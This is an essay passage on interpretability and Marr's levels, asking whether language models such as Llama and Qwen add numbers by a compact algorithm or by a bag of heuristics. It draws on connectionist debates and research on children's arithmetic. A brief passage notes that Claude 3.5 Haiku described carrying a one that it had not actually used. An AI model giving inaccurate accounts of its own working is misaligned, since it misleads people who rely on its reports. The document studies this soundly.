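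A bag of heuristics is also a high-level description. Its variables record which rules apply, and its output is the answer with the most support. It should therefore predict what happens when researchers copy one rule's state from another problem, as well as when they remove it. Nikankin and colleagues mainly tested removal. Baeumel and colleagues came closest to a swap test in Llama 3 8B. When they swapped the neurons for the units digit, the model gave exactly the predicted answer about half the time. This partly supports the idea that the model computes digits separately, but it doesn't show whether rules or circular codes determine each digit.

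*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* counts a clue as a heuristic if using it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. Under this definition, the remainder after division by 10 is a heuristic for addition, because it can't distinguish 85 from 95. Each of Llama's short-period circles would then be a heuristic, though all of them together could form a compact algorithm.

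Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way. The two accounts of Llama's addition might therefore both be correct, since one describes individual neurons and the other describes what groups of them do, except that they disagree over whether the neurons are organised.

Llama's mistakes don't settle the matter either. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. Only an algorithm that includes the exception fits the network exactly, but the simple one may still explain it better if it predicts new cases. Researchers can always reproduce more of Llama's errors by adding heuristics to a list, so the list needs to predict errors they didn't use to write it.

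No experiment of this kind can show that a network has no algorithm. Some algorithm will always fit if the translations are unrestricted, and if they are restricted, a failed search is evidence only against the algorithms the researchers tried, in the places and forms they checked. For example, researchers used rotations to look for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B and found none, which was evidence against column addition but had no bearing on whether Llama adds by combining remainders.

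## Whether there is an algorithmic level above the tensor operations

Marr's algorithmic level lies between what a system computes and what it is made of. When a language model completes "36+59=" with "95", it computes a sum by means of a long series of tensor operations. There are four main positions on what lies between the two:

- Nothing does, because no accurate account of how the model gets 95 is much shorter than the operations themselves.
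- The operations are already the algorithm, so there is no need to look for another one above them.
- There is an algorithm in between, but it is messier than the one in textbooks.
- The answer depends on the task and the range of inputs. A short procedure might describe how a model adds small numbers, for example, but not how it multiplies large ones.

Many of the arguments for these positions come from debates in the 1970s and 1980s about how to explain the mind, and about whether the first network models of memory and language explained anything.

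### Problems with no simpler description

Marr considered the possibility that there is no algorithmic level between a system's task and its low-level operations. *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes two types of theory. A problem has a Type 1 theory if people can say what a system must compute, and why, separately from the algorithms that could do it. The Fourier transform is an example, because its mathematics is the same whichever algorithm computes it. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it by acting at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr's example was protein folding, in which only a few of the possible forces matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it fails if most forces are crucial at some stage.

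Addition has a Type 1 theory, since arithmetic defines what a sum is, but a system that produces sums may work in a Type 2 way. Marr wrote that in mental arithmetic we are doing something well, "but it is not arithmetic", and that we seemed far from understanding any part of it. He didn't say whether mental addition works in a Type 2 way.

He described the two types as the ends of a spectrum, and warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that none exists. The many small design decisions in a large, clumsy program can obscure a simple theory. He also judged Type 2 theories more strictly by their performance, since their "only possible virtue might be that it works". By this standard, the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B should produce correct sums. Researchers could test this by replacing each neuron with the rule it was labeled with and counting how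 many sums the model still got right. Singh and colleagues did something similar with decision trees in Othello-GPT, with fairly good results.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a more recent case for the first position. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it recognises a cat except by pointing to those weights. They argue this is because most of a network's knowledge comes from the world, which is full of facts that follow no short rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them.

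They illustrate the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go appears to need a huge number of rules, and adding the rest to any small set of them would still improve your play considerably. They also doubt a common analogy with physics. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique.

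This is a good reason not to expect a short account of everything a language model knows, but a much weaker reason to expect none for addition, which is more like tic-tac-toe than Go. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find a compact description of trained networks, and suggest that a useful one would let people build a working network without training it. Researchers are close to this for modular addition, since Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with simple formulas. Nobody can do the same for a language model's arithmetic, which may be partly because individual neurons serve several functions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds both to sums with 6 as the tens digit and to text about Lyndon Johnson, so a full account of it would be long even if its role in addition were simple.

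*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit the computations in a transformer. It instead describes language models as implicit Markov kernels, which give the probability of each possible next state from the current state. Here, the current state is the text so far. But this description would also fit a model that did addition by carrying digits from column to column internally, so we can't use it to determine whether a model has an algorithm.

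### Whether the operations are already the algorithm

In the mid-1980s, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed a network model of memory that spreads each memory over many units. The psychologist Donald Broadbent criticised it in *A question of levels* (1985). According to their reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he accepted that the brain probably stores memories this way, but he considered this a matter of implementation and thought psychology should be concerned with the computational level.

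Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, which lies between what is computed and the hardware that computes it. Two methods of sorting a list can produce the same result even though one takes far longer on long lists. How long a task takes, which problems are hard and how performance declines under noise are questions about the algorithm. They used their network to predict these things, so they saw it as a rival to other psychological theories rather than as hardware that might run them.

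Some colleagues of Rumelhart and McClelland compared the network to low-level machine instructions and a psychological theory to the same program in a readable language, such as Pascal. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this was misleading. The two versions are guaranteed to match only if a compiler translated the Pascal into the instructions. If someone wrote the instructions directly, there may be no exact Pascal equivalent. Language models are like the directly written instructions, because training adjusts the weights directly and nobody translated column addition into them. An exact higher-level description therefore isn't guaranteed. One may still exist, since training also produced the modular-addition networks, and researchers found a formula that describes many of them well.

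*Levels Indeed!* places network models at the algorithmic level but doesn't claim that every list of weights is a good explanation. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) describes a stronger connectionist view, in which only the lowest level, that of units and connections, is simple and intelligible. It identifies this level with Marr's algorithmic level. On this view, Llama 3 8B is an algorithm whose constants are its eight billion weights.

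Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, states this position formally and then rejects it. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows stand for operations on data. A network's sequence of matrices could satisfy this definition. But an algorithm should also be something that people can understand and pass on, which a list of matrices is not. Seiller therefore asks whether a program *P* has a succinct algorithm *A*, for which

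size(*A*) ≤ f(size(*P*))

where f grows more slowly than the program does. If f were the square root, for example, a program of a million symbols would need an algorithm of at most a thousand.

Seiller shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get longer, for the same reason that almost no random table has a short formula. So we shouldn't expect a typical setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and the networks that learned modular addition are the kind of rare exception the result allows. Seiller's definition also requires a program to implement an algorithm exactly. Seiller leaves approximate implementation, which matters more for language models, to future work.

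In this framework, one program can implement several algorithms. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. A more specific version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, as in 48 − 18 − 18 = 12. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the general one, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the general one. Similarly, "add the positions on several circles" could correctly describe a network whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

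The first two positions are therefore less opposed to the third than they seem. We can call the tensor operations an algorithm and still ask whether a shorter one exists above them.

Recent papers that apply Marr's levels to AI draw the boundaries in different places. Ku and colleagues list circuits and activation patching under the implementation level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) says that mechanistic interpretability is strongest at the implementation level and overlaps with the study of prompts at the algorithmic level. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) instead defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about consciousness in AI, finds Marr's implementation level too broad and divides it into three.

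In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr listed four levels instead of his later three, with a level between the algorithm and the hardware for the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm. This would fit Feucht and colleagues' account of Llama 3.1 8B, with adding remainders as the algorithm, the groups of neurons for each period as the mechanism, and the computer chips as the hardware. Whether heuristic neurons count as algorithm or implementation is thus partly a matter of labels, but the choice of label doesn't affect whether some shorter description predicts what those neurons do.

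### Rules that are only approximately true

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a network's exact laws hold only for its individual units. Rules stated in familiar concepts, such as "carry the one", would then be incomplete or slightly wrong. He rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs, because then an exact account in familiar concepts would exist. He offered this as a hypothesis to guide research.

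Smolensky, like Rumelhart and McClelland, compared symbolic and network descriptions to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are easier to use and give nearly the same predictions over a wide range, but physicists know where they fail and why. Smolensky thought a theory of networks should likewise explain where symbolic rules fail and why.

In Qwen3-4B, an exact rule for carries describes the model almost perfectly when the carry potential is about halfway between two whole numbers, but less well near a whole number. The noise formula that Wen and colleagues fitted therefore shows where this rule is reliable, but it doesn't establish how the model finds the carry.

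We also need the simpler description to say that a model has made a mistake inside its calculation. An exact description of Qwen3-4B would list what it does with each input. We can say that it carried 2 when it should have carried 1 only if we compare it with the correct carrying procedure. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about representation. If an internal state represents the carry, it must be possible for that state to be wrong, so we sometimes have to prefer a simple description that fits imperfectly to a complicated one that fits exactly.

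Marr also thought that people might use rough versions of clean methods. In *Vision* (1982), he observed that people are poor at judging an object's shape from its shading and may rely on simplistic assumptions that are often false. He still thought it worthwhile to work out how to do the task properly, because this would help researchers find "the particular poor man's version that we ourselves use". Similarly, researchers studying arithmetic in language models could recognise circular codes partly because they already knew how to add with angles.

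These arguments favour the third and fourth positions. The evidence also points to differences between tasks, since circular codes explain Llama's addition better than they explain GPT-J's multiplication or division. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that even within one task, a single layer of their network held different quantities for different inputs. But a claim that a rule holds for some range of inputs is useful only if researchers can state the range in advance. Otherwise, they could say of almost any procedure that Llama uses it on the sums where it fits.

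### From "not column addition" to "no algorithm"

A model that doesn't carry digits from column to column may still have an algorithm for addition, because column addition isn't the only one. Parallel adders and circular codes, for example, are the basis of other methods.

A weaker and more reasonable premise is that no description much shorter than the full list of rules predicts the model's answers and its response to internal changes as well as the list does. This would show that the model has no compact algorithm. It wouldn't rule out an algorithm in Marr's sense, because a long list of rules and a way of combining them still specify representations and steps. Nobody has established this premise for a language model.

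Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, use a different premise, which is that an algorithm should work equally well whatever its inputs mean. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The lists contained no duplicates and nothing that the model should leave out. For each model, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between its best and worst categories. They also repeated the test with a tag around every item, so that the model could easily tell where each one began and ended:

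| Model | Gap, plain lists | Gap, tagged lists |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points | 41 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 points | 25 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 points | 3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 6 points | 8 points |

The gaps remained when the researchers matched the lists by number of tokens instead of number of items. Further training on data unrelated to counting also changed which categories were hard for a model. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models "do not implement algorithms; they approximate them".

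The results for o3 and Claude are good evidence against a counting procedure that treats every item alike. The smaller gaps between categories are less convincing, because the best and worst of six categories will usually differ somewhat by chance. Also, o3 generates reasoning text before it answers, so the test can't isolate what it computes in a single forward pass.

The inference from "approximates" to "does not implement" is also doubtful. Ku and colleagues describe the algorithmic level as explaining how a system approximates the ideal solution to its problem. They also note that content affects people's reasoning in similar ways. People are more likely to judge a logical argument valid if they agree with its conclusion, although validity doesn't depend on this. Cognitive scientists distinguish an ability from how well someone uses it on a given occasion, so they wouldn't take such errors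 as proof that people have no procedure for reasoning.

### From a good prediction to the rule itself

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system follows a rule because the rule predicts what it does. Marr's 1977 paper gives an example from vision research. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in the brightness of single points or in how the brightness of pairs of points is related. This simple rule fitted much of the data, but Julesz also found textures that differed in the second way and still looked the same. Marr suspected that vision relies on a messy set of grouping processes and that the rule only approximates their combined effect. He concluded that a theory can often predict performance correctly when the true explanation is "quite different in nature".

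*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to human thought. People's behaviour may fit a symbolic system because that system correctly describes the problem they are solving, while mechanisms more like neural networks closely approximate the solution.

Correct sums are consistent with any valid method of adding, and different methods can also produce the same errors. To conclude that a model runs a particular rule, we also need evidence that the rule's intermediate steps correspond to states inside the model, and that changing those states has the effects the rule implies. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping internal states between sums and questions about months supports this for one step, the state that holds the sum, but doesn't show that the model reached the sum by rotating a point around a circle.

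### How people add

In 1987, Robert Siegler examined how long young children took to add two small numbers. On average, the time depended mainly on the smaller number, as it would if children always counted up from the larger one (for 9 + 3, "10, 11, 12"). But when Siegler asked the children how they had solved each problem, they reported counting up only about a third of the time. Otherwise they said they had remembered the answer, counted from one, split the problem into easier parts or guessed. Averaging had made a mixture of methods look like a single procedure. Averaging a language model's results over thousands of sums could hide a mixture in the same way.

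Siegler didn't conclude that the children had no algorithm. He and Jeff Shrager had published a computer model of such choices in 1984. In this model, a problem like 3 + 4 has links of different strengths to several possible answers. The simulated child gives a remembered answer if its link is strong enough, and otherwise uses a slower method, such as counting.

In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described subtraction as a set of small skills and showed that replacing one skill with a faulty version could reproduce a child's wrong answers. For example, some children who work out 62 − 38 answer 36 instead of 24 because they take the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. These children are following a procedure, even though it isn't the textbook one.

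Human arithmetic therefore shows that a system can mix recall, guesses and rules and still be usefully described at the algorithmic level. The comparison with a forward pass is otherwise poor. A child usually tries one method at a time, and psychologists can time the child, watch for finger counting and ask how the child got the answer. In a forward pass, thousands of neurons contribute at once, and an easy sum goes through as many layers as a hard one. A model's own report may also be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried a one.

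The errors also differ. Brown and Burton's children applied a faulty version of a procedure they had learned at school, but nobody taught a language model a procedure to follow within a single pass. When GPT-J's answer is ten too low, the cause seems to be something other than a forgotten carry, though the error may look like one.

The recall step in Siegler and Shrager's model may be the closest human counterpart to a forward pass. In that step, possible answers compete by strength, much as tokens compete by their logits. Their model looks like an algorithm mainly because it also tests whether the memory is strong enough and can count instead if it isn't. A language model has a slower method to fall back on only if it can write out its working instead of answering in one pass.

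### Written working as a level of its own

A language model can add 36 and 59 by writing out the steps of column addition. If each written step depends on the earlier ones, the model is running that algorithm in its text, whatever happens inside each forward pass. Under Seiller's definition, an algorithm specifies operations and how they fit together, but not how a program performs each one. The model could find 6 + 9 by recalling a stored answer or by rotating a point around a circle, and the written algorithm would be the same.

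Smolensky described a similar arrangement in 1988. He distinguished an "intuitive processor", which is responsible for most skilled behaviour, from a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows instructions. He argued that a network could provide both if it could process language. It might store the rule "if a column adds up to ten or more, carry one". When a column did add up to ten or more, the network would recall the whole rule and carry out its second half. Retrieving a rule would be parallel, but the network would follow the rules in sequence because it could interpret only one instruction at a time. Smolensky expected ordinary concepts to describe this rule-following fairly precisely, even though they described intuition only roughly.

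Language models can follow verbal rules, unlike most networks of that time. They also keep their intermediate results in text that they read again and that people can see.

A model can write down the steps of an algorithm without having used them. Haiku described carrying only after it had answered, so the description can't have produced the answer. Even when the working comes first, a model might have already computed a short sum internally and write the steps only because people usually do. Researchers could test this by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" in the working and letting the model continue. If it relies on the text, it should answer 85. An answer of 95 would be harder to interpret, since the model might have either ignored the written carry or detected and corrected the error.

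This is an interchange intervention on text. It avoids much of the difficulty of finding algorithms inside a network, because researchers don't have to work out which internal direction represents the carry. They can more easily establish that a model runs column addition over many forward passes than establish what it does in a single pass.

A network can also internalise a written procedure. Smolensky predicted that as a network practised a task by following rules, its connections would gradually change to produce the answer directly from the problem. Something similar happened when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written steps from a network's training in multiplication. The network still collected the products of digits by column, so its internal method kept some of the structure of the written one, whereas Smolensky expected intuition to differ in character from rule-following.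 *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) also explores training by decomposition as a way to get language models to execute an algorithm for an arithmetic function.

Even when the algorithm written in the text is exact, how reliably a model carries it out still depends on its forward passes. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 1,000-step calculation without error only about 37% of the time.
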